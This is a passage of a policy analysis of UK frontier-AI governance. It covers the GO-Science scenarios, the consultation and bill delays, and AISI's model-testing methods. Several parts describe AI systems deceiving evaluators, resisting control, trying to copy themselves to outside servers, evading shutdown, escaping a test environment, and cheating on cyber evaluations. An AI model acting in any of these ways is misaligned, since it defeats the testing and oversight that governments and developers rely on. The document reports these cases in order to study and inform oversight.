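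### Building five futures

GO-Science also responded to the uncertainty by writing scenarios, which are stories about how the world might look in 2030. It does not offer them as predictions. It started from 27 factors that were important to the future of AI and highly uncertain, and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

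For each of five critical uncertainties, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes, which gave 2⁵ = 32 possible worlds. For capability, the low extreme was gradual improvement in systems that respond to prompts under human oversight, and the high extreme was an early AGI that improves itself and sets its own goals.

The team then checked all 40 pairs of outcomes from different axes for any that could not plausibly occur together. Each implausible pair ruled out eight of the 32 worlds, and the check left 13. Experts voted on those, which helped GO-Science choose five that it considered diverse and interesting. It then wrote a full narrative for each and scored it from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on every axis.

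| 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Two of the five worlds contain extremely capable AI, but GO-Science chose the worlds for their variety, so that proportion is not an estimate of how likely such AI is.

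### Testing a law against all five

The Government Office for Science left new British policies out of the scenarios so that officials could add their own and test them. For each scenario, officials ask what would help or hinder the policy, whether people in 2030 would consider it a success, who would gain or lose, and what the government would need to change now to make it work.

A law could forbid developers to release a frontier model in Britain until a state body has tested it for dangerous capabilities. GO-Science did not publish a worked test of such a law, but its narratives suggest most of what that test would show.

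| World | What happens to the law | What officials might add |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source developers combine several narrow systems into a dangerous one. Each part might have passed, and serious harm follows within weeks. | Duties on people who modify or combine models, and ways to trace models after release |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A few large firms control the models, so enforcement is easy. The models pass, and unemployment rises anyway. | Employment and tax policy, since better testing would not help |
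| AI "Wild West" | Testers face a flood of products from many countries. Criminals do great harm with only moderately capable tools. | Lighter duties for small developers, and more policing of misuse |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | There is one main system to test. It passes, but it may have recognised the test. | Testing that continues after release, and a power of recall |
| AI Disappoints | Few models are dangerous enough to fail, and the law adds costs while investors are leaving. | A threshold that exempts weaker models |

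In its simplest form, the law does little good in any of the five scenarios. It matters most in the "knife edge" scenario, where it could also do harm, because a pass might persuade people to trust a deceptive system with important tasks. GO-Science suggested that officials plan for a similar shock, in which AI systems pass the checks that government and laboratories have agreed, but the checks fail because nobody can evaluate a general intelligence across all its uses.

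The law would work better in the two scenarios with the most capable AI if it included continued testing, a power of recall and duties on people who modify models. Officials could learn this in an afternoon, before anyone drafted a bill. They would still need to judge whether the changes were worth their cost, which depends partly on how likely those two scenarios are.

### Haste, and no good news

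GO-Science developed the scenarios quickly for the summit and warned that it might have missed evidence or perspectives, and that parts of the work could soon be out of date. It also said in *Future risks of frontier AI* that more research from the behavioural and social sciences would have helped.

The Government Office for Science deliberately left largely favourable futures out of its scenarios without new British policy, because most of the experts thought governments would have to act to contain the risks. This is coherent, but it means officials can't use the set to see how a law performs in a world where AI would have turned out well without it and the law is mostly a burden. AI Disappoints comes closest, but AI does little good in that scenario.

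Thirty-two members of the public discussed the scenarios in workshops. They put safety above every other consideration and liked the AI Disappoints scenario best. They also found risks easier to imagine than benefits. The Government Office for Science accepted that the design of the scenarios had probably contributed to this, though participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw the scenarios.

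In its October 2023 paper, GO-Science published short versions of the five scenarios and promised a full report "shortly". It dated that report January 2024 but did not publish it until April 2025, although government guidelines recommend publishing evidence early. The public therefore went about 18 months without the scores, the full method or the grid for testing policies. Each scenario came with a list of turning points for 2025, which the public first saw when that year was nearly a third over.

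### The 2026 update

In June 2026, GO-Science published a new set of scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, which it wrote with AISI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. There are now six critical uncertainties. After comments from reviewers, the team separated job losses from adoption, since firms can use AI widely without replacing their workers. It also renamed "safety" to "security", which covers both whether AI stays under control and how well malicious people can exploit it.

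| 2026 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are rough. Slow Burn, for example, gets 3 for access in its narrative but 2 in an appendix. The scores are also relative to the time of writing, so a 1 for capability represents much more capable AI in the 2026 set than in the 2023 set. In AI Disappoints, the 2023 scenario with the least capable AI, systems in 2030 struggle with multi-step tasks and usually need close human oversight. In Slow Burn, its 2026 counterpart, they outperform experts in software engineering and cyber security and write nearly all code.

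The Government Office for Science added the Augmented Growth scenario to give a more balanced picture. In it, AI systems mostly behave as intended, unemployment stays stable and allies share safety standards. This partly makes up for the lack of good news in the 2023 scenarios, but it fits awkwardly with the rule against including new British policy, because the countries that agree on the standards include Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

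Thirteen departments and public bodies took part in the workshops. The Government Office for Science names 16 outside experts who reviewed the work or gave advice, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge and the economists Diane Coyle and Anton Korinek. It named 29 in the earlier scenarios report. Legg, Wooldridge and Korinek also contributed in 2023.

The update treats loss of control much more directly. In the 2023 knife-edge scenario, nobody knows whether the system is deceiving its evaluators, but in the update's Take-Off scenario the leading system is doing so. It acquired goals of resisting human control and gaining influence during training, and its operators haven't noticed. They have given it significant control over critical systems because they fear losing an arms race. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside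 server, but incidents look isolated and fixes appear to work. Looking ahead to 2040, the Government Office for Science says that such a system could, in the most extreme case, pose an existential threat.

Operators could lose control of AI even if progress slows. In the Open Frontier scenario, they occasionally lose control of systems that then accumulate resources and evade shutdown. The OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in summer 2026 were a much milder example of loss of control. In its review of the evidence, the Government Office for Science also describes a gradual route, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back. It judges that AI will probably reach human-level capabilities, particularly in dangerous fields such as cyber attack, before anyone has a robust way to align it.

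Among its key findings, the Government Office for Science now says that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" without government intervention. The 2023 statement that many experts thought this highly unlikely does not appear alongside this finding. GO-Science may have left it out because it had decided not to estimate how likely each scenario was, so the omission doesn't show that the experts changed their minds.

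### One department's use

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) reports that departments have used the scenarios widely and that they are in regular demand. Its one detailed example is the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the framework to test its own strategy. The department's officials interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others, anonymised and coded the transcripts, analysed them by theme and used the results to revise their scenarios. In 2023, GO-Science gave less detail about how it turned its own interviews into findings.

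The health department used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, reasoning that health and care depended on how Britain would use advanced AI, not on whether it would exist. It also reinterpreted "security" as whether governance could manage risk without constraining competitiveness. That is a sensible question for a health department, but it is very different from whether people will be able to control AI. The example shows that officials used the scenarios, but not that any policy changed as a result.

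### Planning without probabilities

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) avoids attaching probabilities to its scenarios on principle. In 2026, it argued that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. In *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023), it had called quantitative forecasting a limited tool that often over- or underestimates technological progress.

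There are good reasons to present scenarios without probabilities. The same experts' answers can yield very different probabilities depending on how an official averages them, and a minister who saw only one of those figures would think the government knew more than it did. Scenarios let officials prepare for an alarming future without first agreeing on how likely it is. If one policy works better than another in all five scenarios, officials can choose between them without knowing the probabilities.

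They do make a difference when a policy wins in some worlds and loses in others, as most policies will. Suppose a minister can fund either research on keeping AI under control or subsidies to help small firms adopt it. Say the research is worth 100 units in a world like Take-Off and nothing elsewhere, while the subsidies are worth nothing in that world and 10 units in any other. If *p* is the probability of a world like Take-Off, the research is the better choice when

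100*p* > 10(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. A minister could study all five narratives and still not know whether *p* is 2% or 20%. This is a serious weakness in a tool for setting priorities.

Without published probabilities, officials end up using their own unstated ones. The health department may have done so when it set aside both scenarios in which AI progress slows. The Government Office for Science also had to make a rough judgement of likelihood to call its scenarios plausible. In 2023, it used "plausible" for futures that its experts generally felt could happen, although some thought the knife-edge outcomes were implausible by 2030.

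Putting a percentage on each scenario would not solve the problem, because the scenarios can overlap, so the percentages need not add up to 100, and they are so detailed that none is likely to come true in full. It would be better to ask experts how likely particular outcomes are, and to use the scenarios to plan responses to those outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did something close to this in 2025, but only for the speed of AI progress. Estimating the chance that people would also lose control of very capable systems would require a separate question.

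## The 2023 white paper consultation and the AI bill that was promised

In 2023, while GO-Science was interviewing experts it had chosen, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology held an open consultation on how Britain should regulate AI. The department published its proposals, a count of the answers and a long reply, so outsiders can follow this process much more closely than they can follow the work on GO-Science's scenarios.

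The UK government published its proposals on 29 March 2023 in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers often use white papers to set out plans for a law, but the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, planned not to legislate at first. Existing regulators, rather than a new AI regulator, would apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions and seek redress. Ministers expected to give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles later, but would not do so if the principles worked without it. They cited a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who had warned that regulating AI too early could stifle innovation.

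Donelan wanted to regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself. Her example was a chatbot, which poses very different risks when it summarises an article and when it gives medical advice. This approach is sensible for most AI, but it works less well when the danger lies in what a model can do for anyone who gets hold of it. Ministers saw part of this difficulty with foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and others adapt to many tasks, and admitted that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit. They still judged specific action on foundation models "premature", and thought that making developers too responsible for how others used their models would hamper innovation.

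The white paper discussed catastrophic risks in a box about a proposed central risk function, a team that would monitor AI risks across the economy. These would include "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from AGI and the use of AI in biological attacks. Ministers gave no estimate there to support "low probability".

### Three questions out of 33

The department asked 33 questions, three of them about foundation models. It asked what difficulties these models would create for regulators trying to decide who was legally responsible for an outcome, whether measuring compute (the computing power used to train a model) could help to govern them, and whether other approaches would work better. Ministers had suggested making developers report models above a certain size, because compute is easier to measure than data or talent.

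The department did not ask how likely a catastrophe was, which capabilities would be dangerous, whether developers should have to test models before release, or what evidence would justify a law. A virologist worried about engineered pathogens could raise the subject when asked whether the principles covered the risks of AI, or when invited to add any other thoughts. People mostly answer the questions they are asked, so the small number who mentioned extinction is poor evidence of how many were worried about it.

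### Who answered

The consultation closed on 21 June 2023, after 12 weeks. The UK government's reply, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), reports 409 written responses. The department discarded 50 as duplicates, blanks or spam, leaving 359. Officials also spoke to 364 people, 278 of them at 19 roundtables and the rest at outside events, in bilateral meetings and in talks with regulators. The department heard from more than 545 different people and organisations in total, so a fair number must have contributed in more than one way.

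Most of the written responses came from businesses, trade associations and trade unions. Individuals were the next largest group, followed by universities, research groups and think tanks. The arts were heavily represented, and several creative organisations sent identical or nearly identical letters about copyright. The roundtables covered subjects such as open-source software, public trust, health care and the effects of AI on marginalised communities. One of the academic events was about AI safety, but the department listed none on biological weapons or cyber attack.

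The published list names 207 respondents, including Microsoft, Stability AI, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the British Pest Control Association. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are not on it. They may still have responded, because the department named only those who used its online survey and agreed to publication. It did not name the senders of the 150 submissions it counted from email. Donelan wrote in her foreword that all three companies supported the government's approach, but it is unclear whether they said so in the consultation or in a private meeting.

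Officials read 84 email submissions that did not follow the numbered questions, but left them out of the proportions they reported. When the department wrote that half of respondents held a view, it meant half of at most 275 submissions, and often fewer, since not everyone answered every question. A specialist who sent a long argument about one danger would have been more likely to be left out of these figures than a firm that ticked the boxes.

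### What respondents said about frontier AI

Unlike GO-Science, the department defined the terms it used for numbers of respondents. "Some" meant between a tenth and a fifth of those who answered a question, "a small number" meant fewer than ten people, and "many" meant a lot of people but not more than half.

Many respondents to the white paper consultation thought that foundation models might need their own rules. Nearly a quarter said that these models made it hard to determine who was legally responsible when something went wrong. Half considered compute an inadequate basis for regulation, mainly because they expected technical progress to soon make any threshold obsolete, while nearly half thought it would be of some use alongside other measures. Respondents also favoured audits and evaluations of models, and some wanted to make them compulsory.

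When the department invited other thoughts, "a few" respondents (which should mean less than a tenth on the department's scale) raised existential risk. A separate set of questions about the policy's costs and benefits drew 64 written responses. Nearly half of those said the government had not adequately addressed all the risks, and many of that group mentioned existential and systemic risks or unexpected harms.

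Only "a small number" of respondents (fewer than ten) wanted statutory requirements on foundation models, while "a few" supported moratoriums, bans or limits. Taken literally, this means that more respondents wanted to ban or limit the models than to place legal requirements on them, which is hard to believe because a ban is a legal requirement. Officials probably put each answer under the most specific label that fitted, in which case the first figure understates support for legislation. In answer to another question, around a quarter said that new laws or powers would be necessary to allocate responsibility fairly.

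At the roundtables, industry participants also disagreed about whether licences for foundation models would encourage responsible behaviour or let a few established companies dominate the market. Academics and think tanks thought checks before release were essential, but disagreed about how far to single out the developers of foundation models.

One specialist submission is public because its authors posted it themselves. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a British think tank that works on extreme risks. CLTR's *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* separates dangers by the point at which they arise: when a developer trains a model, when the model spreads to people who might misuse it, when someone deploys it unsafely, and when its wider effects build up in society. The think tank thought the government should first find out what developers were doing, then define good practice,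 and then enforce it. It made three recommendations:

- Ministers should require developers, deployers and users of foundation models to follow technical standards straight away, and lay the groundwork for regulating frontier models.
- The leading laboratories should join a voluntary pilot in which they shared their compute use and the results of capability tests with the government.
- The central risk function should follow the "three lines of defence" model, in which the people who run an activity manage its risks, a separate team oversees them, and independent auditors check both.

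CLTR also warned that parts of the white paper might soon be out of date. Less than three months after its publication, concern about risks to society as a whole had grown, and the government had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI safety.

### The reply of February 2024

Ministers replied more than seven months after the consultation closed, although Cabinet Office guidance allows twelve weeks. In 2023 they had called action on foundation models premature, but they now wrote that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured", and made a case for binding requirements on the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems.

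They illustrated the case with an invented accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier. The tool discriminates against a job applicant because it relies on a foundation model that a foreign company built using biased data. The applicant sues. The law will usually hold the accountancy firm responsible, which could not have found or fixed the fault, rather than the company that could have.

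The example concerns a rejected job application, but the same reasoning applies to a catastrophe. If a terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen, the terrorist is the last person in the chain, and liability will not deter someone already willing to commit mass murder. The developer is much better placed to prevent the attack.

Ministers did not think the time had come to legislate. They would do so only if they had concluded that:

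1. existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
2. they had identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
3. they could not be confident that every relevant company would carry out its voluntary commitments effectively;
4. existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
5. binding rules would reduce the risks significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

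Doubt about any one of these conditions would be enough to prevent a law, which puts the burden of proof on people who want legislation. Ministers could instead have promised to legislate unless developers showed that they had the risks under control. They also did not say how they would measure adequacy or confidence, so an expert who wanted to argue that the conditions had been met would not have known what to prove. The last condition is particularly hard to meet because it requires confidence about the effects of rules before anyone in Britain has tried them.

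By then, the department had a central risk function, a team with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law. Ministers promised to consult selected experts during 2024 on a register of AI risks. This work appears to have produced the departmental register that Dan Jarvis cited in February 2026, which includes loss of control.

Ministers also announced more than £100 million, including £80 million for nine research hubs working on subjects from mathematics to health care. Regulators were to get £10 million to improve their understanding of AI. The government had asked 14 bodies, including Ofcom and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, to publish their plans for AI, and an even split of the £10 million would give each about £700,000. None of this filled the gap ministers had just described, that the most capable models did not fit neatly within any regulator's remit.

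### Where the change of tone came from

If the responses had caused the change, one would expect ministers to have moved furthest where respondents pushed hardest. They didn't.

| Subject | What respondents said | What ministers did |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty on regulators to have regard to the principles | Most agreed it would strengthen regulators' mandates | Kept the principles voluntary for the time being |
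| Shared team of AI experts for regulators | Over three-quarters thought it the most effective way to fill gaps in expertise | Replaced it with the £10 million fund |
| Central functions, including risk assessment | Nearly all were in favour | Went ahead as planned |
| Compute as a basis for regulation | Half thought it inadequate | Proposed to combine it with tests of capability |
| Statutory requirements on foundation models | Fewer than ten asked for them in so many words | Accepted the case in principle |

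Ministers were free to disregard the totals because the consultation was not binding. They dropped the shared team of experts after regulators, who would have had to use it, asked for help with tools and skills in their own fields. The combined threshold also looks like a real response to criticism. Ministers accepted that compute was an imperfect guide to a model's capabilities, but argued that some controls might have to apply before anyone knew what those capabilities were.

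The consultation probably contributed most to the argument about legal responsibility. The department had asked about it directly, many people had answered, and ministers said they were exploring rules for developers because of "repeated calls" for intervention. But they slightly overstated the answers. In the body of the reply, they wrote that a majority disagreed that existing law would allocate responsibility fairly. In an annex, they reported the weaker finding that most respondents "either disagreed or neither agreed nor disagreed".

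The new urgency about the most powerful systems cannot have come from the consultation responses, because the department had hardly asked about those systems' dangers. Ministers said they had also drawn on the Bletchley summit of November 2023 and the conversations leading up to it. When they set out the case for new responsibilities, they cited Rishi Sunak's speech before the summit, the government's own papers on frontier risk, and an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. The department also didn't need a consultation to learn that frontier models might be dangerous, because it had many specialists of its own. The number of officials working on AI there had risen from about 20 in February 2023 to more than 160 by the end of the year, including the new institute's staff.

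Industry's part is harder to judge. Ministers cited leading laboratories' ambitions to build systems more capable than people as a reason to expect great changes, but treated the companies' voluntary commitments as a reason to delay legislation. Seven companies had published safety policies before the summit, and leading developers had agreed to let the government test their models. Industry therefore seems to have helped both to make the subject urgent and to postpone a law. There is no public record of what its executives told ministers in private.

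CLTR's submission shows why these influences are difficult to separate. It responded to the consultation but referred to events that ministers were also watching. When the government later adopted something close to the think tank's plan, with voluntary testing and a published guide to good practice, it may have been following the advice or reacting to the same news.

The section on binding rules ended with the questions ministers still had to answer: which risks regulation should address, which systems it should cover, at what stage it might be necessary to pause a model's development, and whether certain capabilities should trigger controls on open release. These were much better questions for experts on catastrophic risk than the three in the white paper. Ministers promised to discuss them with experts, publish a series of papers and give an update on developers' responsibilities by the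 end of 2024, but they lost a general election in July.

### From a manifesto promise to section 248

Labour had gone further than the Conservatives by promising in its manifesto "binding regulation" on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, without the five conditions. The new government made a similar commitment in the King's Speech of July 2024, in which the monarch reads out ministers' plans for legislation. It also said it would consult on a bill.

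This consultation should have been more useful than the one in 2023, because ministers had already decided to legislate and could have asked experts about the details. They could have asked which tests reliably detect whether a model can help with biological weapons, how long before release a tester needs access to a model, and how to write a threshold that does not go out of date within a year. But the government delayed the consultation, and by October 2026 it had neither opened it nor published a bill.

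Ministers did obtain a narrower power, in section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. As Rough explains, the Act allows the government to make regulations on AI safety, particularly about harms from illegal AI-generated content. Making regulations is quicker than passing another Act, but Parliament usually cannot amend the details. Ministers had not used the section 248 power by mid-October.

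Section 248 is a poor substitute for what Labour promised. The manifesto focused on the companies that build the most powerful models, while the new power mainly covers what AI systems produce. The power might conceivably help with a chatbot that gives out criminal instructions, but it is much harder to see how a rule about illegal content would deal with a model that copies itself to another server, since it need not produce any illegal content.

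### The argument over a bill in October 2026

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that at that autumn's Labour conference the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the lack of a bill. Narayan said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system and because copyright law made it illegal to develop the usual kind of frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

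Lawyers disputed the point about copyright. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train a model on material it owns or is licensed to use. In practice, licences for enormous amounts of text are difficult and expensive to get. A developer that trains without them risks a civil claim from the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

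Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing, another law firm, pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI. Getty, a picture agency, claimed that Stability had copied its photographs to train an image generator, but dropped that part of the claim after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK. The case shows how little protection the supposed ban offers, because a company can train its model abroad and people in Britain can still use it or be harmed by someone else's use of it.

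Even a strict copyright law would be the wrong way to control dangerous AI, because it would block a harmless model trained on pirated novels but allow a dangerous one trained on properly licensed virology papers. The lack of data centres will not last as a safeguard either, because the state is paying to expand Britain's computing power. The previous government committed more than £1.5 billion to public supercomputers in 2023.

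Narayan's remarks contain a better argument against a bill. If companies build the most dangerous systems abroad, a British law may not affect the decisions that matter, and it could reduce investment in the country while leaving the danger almost unchanged. Ministers had also said in 2024 that early rules might fail to address the risks and quickly become obsolete. Some of the businesses they consulted feared that regulation would protect the largest companies from competition.

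These objections are serious against a bad bill, but weaker against one that covered any company offering a frontier model in Britain, wherever the model was trained, and required tests before release. Such a law would not stop a laboratory in California from losing control of a model it used only internally, but it could stop a company from selling British customers a model that gave substantial help with a biological weapon. It would also give officials a right to information they now have to ask for.

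The main argument for legislation is that voluntary commitments are least reliable when they matter most. Ministers conceded in 2024 that companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems, and that their commercial incentives might not always match the public good. A company that is behind its rivals has the most to gain from skipping a test. By October 2026 campaigners could also cite reports of AI agents from American laboratories attacking government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States. Breese recounts that the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly, had added to the pressure. Select committees were also asking for a bill.

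In 2023, CLTR proposed that Britain begin with voluntary information-sharing while it prepared to regulate frontier models. Britain has now had nearly three years of voluntary testing, which should have produced some of the understanding the Conservatives said they needed before legislating. The argument that it is too early for a law is therefore weaker than it was.

The Conservatives' conditions do not bind Labour, but they are a fair test of the case for a bill. The escape of agents from OpenAI's test environment in the summer of 2026 suggests that existing safeguards were inadequate. The AI Security Institute depends on developers' goodwill, so it is hard to be confident that every company will always cooperate. It was still uncertain which measures would work and whether their benefits would justify their costs, and a consultation on a draft bill would have been a good way to find out.

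### What an unopened consultation costs

A promise to consult can be worse than no promise, because ministers can answer questions about legislation by saying that people will have a chance to comment, even if the consultation never happens. Campaigners and researchers may also put off detailed proposals until they see what the government has in mind.

The main loss is that experts have no draft text to criticise. They can already say a good deal about whether frontier AI is dangerous. But until someone publishes a definition and a testing rule, they cannot say whether the definition would miss a model made by combining two smaller ones, or whether a laboratory could evade the rule by releasing its system in stages. Developers cannot estimate what compliance would cost them. Ministers also lose the chance to learn about these problems before a bill reaches Parliament, after which any change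 begins to look like a retreat.

The government also has no duty to reply to an expert who sends the department an unsolicited paper. After the white paper consultation, it had to account for the responses it received, and its account was detailed enough for outsiders to find where the summary and the annex disagree. The courts are unlikely to help, because their usual remedy is to strike down a decision, and ministers who neither consult nor legislate make very few decisions that a court could strike down.

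In the meantime, advice reaches the government through meetings and private papers. This favours people ministers already know, and above all the companies, whose cooperation ministers need to test the models. A small research group that could raise a good objection to a company's account of its safeguards may never see that account.

Consulting can also be slow, and the 2023 exercise took almost a year from the white paper to the reply. A technical proposal could become outdated in that time. But the government could have asked a few precise questions, allowed six weeks for replies and published the answers as they arrived. Instead, the tally of responses to the white paper shows what people thought in June 2023, before the Bletchley summit and three years before AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers.

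## The AI Security Institute: specialists who test the models

While governments of both parties put off a law on frontier AI, they hired people who could examine the models. In June 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to take the job. Those figures come from the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which Rishi Sunak's government launched inside the department that summer.

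The unit's chair, Ian Hogarth, wanted a neutral third party to test the models, since otherwise the companies would be "marking their own homework". A consultation cannot do this, because it collects opinions about what a model might do, and very few of the people who answered the white paper could have run an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. Government employees could do this if the developer agreed, and Sunak had announced that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI would give the unit deep access to their models.

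Hogarth measured the unit's growth by its staff's combined years of experience in frontier AI. Rajkumar had three years. The team had more than 50 by early September, and the Frontier AI Taskforce announced in its second report that it had 150 by the end of October. These totals don't show how many people joined, but the team did grow. Recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft and several safety research groups, and the research director, Yarin Gal, kept a post at Oxford.

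The Frontier AI Taskforce also had an expert advisory board to "guide and shape" its work, according to BusinessCloud. Two of the first seven members were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI working on making language models do what people intend. Three were senior national security officials, including the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The others were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the Bletchley summit, and none of the seven joined as a specialist in pathogens or chemical weapons.

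Hogarth's report gave the board no power to approve tests or publish advice of its own, and at least three of its seven members already worked for the government. The board was probably more useful for introducing AI researchers to intelligence officials than as a check on the unit. An older body, the AI Council, had advised ministers from 2019 until it ended in 2023, with members from business, universities and public life. In effect, employees and a small board replaced a standing committee of outsiders.

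### From start-up to the centre of government

In November 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, by the trade association techUK, listed the institute's three priorities as evaluating advanced models, carrying out basic safety research and helping others exchange information. By February 2024 the institute's staff had begun testing models before release.

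The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle left to other parts of the department. Kyle also created a team on criminal misuse and told the institute to test models from any country, whether closed or available for anyone to download.

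The new remit was narrower than the original one. In 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce had recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating social harms, and planned a range of social tests with a non-profit partner. AISI still studied society after the change. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* included work on political persuasion and a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, a third of whom had used AI for emotional support or companionship in the past year. The renaming mattered least for catastrophic risk. Kyle kept weapons and cyber attacks at the centre of the remit, and ended the letter by saying that the government could not ignore the possibility of danger from the models themselves.

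Andy Burnham's government abolished the department in July 2026, and responsibility for AISI moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Computer Weekly reported that peers were worried about the disruption. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, expected such a reorganisation to take 12 months, "an eternity in AI".

The move brought the testers closer to the Prime Minister. It also put them in the same office as the AI Taskforce, whose main aims are to raise growth and spread AI through public services (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan leads the AI Taskforce and also speaks for AISI in Parliament. A minister with both jobs will hear about a dangerous model quickly, but may be reluctant to make the danger public in the same week as a large investment.

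AISI had more than 100 technical specialists in October 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). Its budget appears to be about $80 million a year, judging by an Associated Press report that put its American counterpart's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British figure (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

### How specialists turn a worry into a test

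AISI cannot directly test whether someone with no scientific training could use a model to make a biological weapon, so its specialists test parts of the job: understanding the science, writing a workable laboratory procedure, carrying it out, and finding out what went wrong when it fails.

They then write tasks for each part. AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry, as well as longer tasks in which a model must write a complete procedure. For cyber attacks, the specialists build a simulated network and hide flags in it, which are short pieces of text that a model can reach only by breaking in.

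A model's score means little until someone knows how people would do, so AISI gives its science questions to people with PhDs or equivalent experience. They averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI then reports a model's score *m* relative to the experts' score *h*:

relative score = (*m* − *h*) / *h*.

By 2025 the best models had reached about +0.6 in biology, which means a score of roughly 61%. Most scientists know one area of their subject very well, so a model with broad knowledge can beat a panel of experts on average without matching each one in their own area.

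For misuse, the most important comparison is with novices. In an uplift study, researchers give one group of people a model and another group only the internet, and measure how much better the first group does. AISI asked non-experts to write a virology procedure. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This figure compares odds rather than success rates, so if one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, about one in three of the model group would have.

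AISI usually runs each model ten times on each task, because the same model may succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday. It averages the success rates and reports a standard error of

SE = *s* / √*n*,

where *n* is the number of tasks and *s* is the standard deviation of the success rates across them. With 25 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 8 percentage points, so a model that averaged 50% could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 34% to 66%. This covers only the luck of which tasks the specialists happened to write. If all 25 miss what an attacker would find difficult, the formula will not reveal it.

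A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the tools and instructions that engineers give it. AISI's engineers spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one model, which raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The model could also reach a 25% success rate with about an eighth of the computing it had needed before. An attacker who worked on the scaffold for longer than the testers did might therefore get more out of the same model.

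Cyber tests are the simplest to grade, since a model either finds the flag or doesn't. For written answers, AISI mostly uses other language models as judges. These judges score laboratory procedures out of ten, and a mark below five means that at least one essential component is missing. Scientists have carried out some of the procedures in a real laboratory to check that the marks are meaningful, but AISI says the reliability of its automatic judges is still a major concern. Cyber results can also be misleading, because a model that finds a shortcut has shown some skill, but perhaps not the one being tested. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

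The results go to the developer and to other parts of the government. Narayan told an MP in March 2026 that AISI's testing had identified many vulnerabilities in models, and that AISI recommends ways for developers to reduce the risks. Until December 2025, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies rather than with the public, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

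### What the tests found

The trends report summarises two years of tests on more than 30 models. Some of its main results were:

| Subject | Test | Earlier result or human baseline | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Open-ended questions | Experts: 38% | Best models about 60% better than experts |
| Laboratory problems | Advice on experiments that go wrong | Experts: 44% | Best models almost 90% better than experts |
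| Cyber | Tasks for someone early in a cyber security career | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% on average for the best models |
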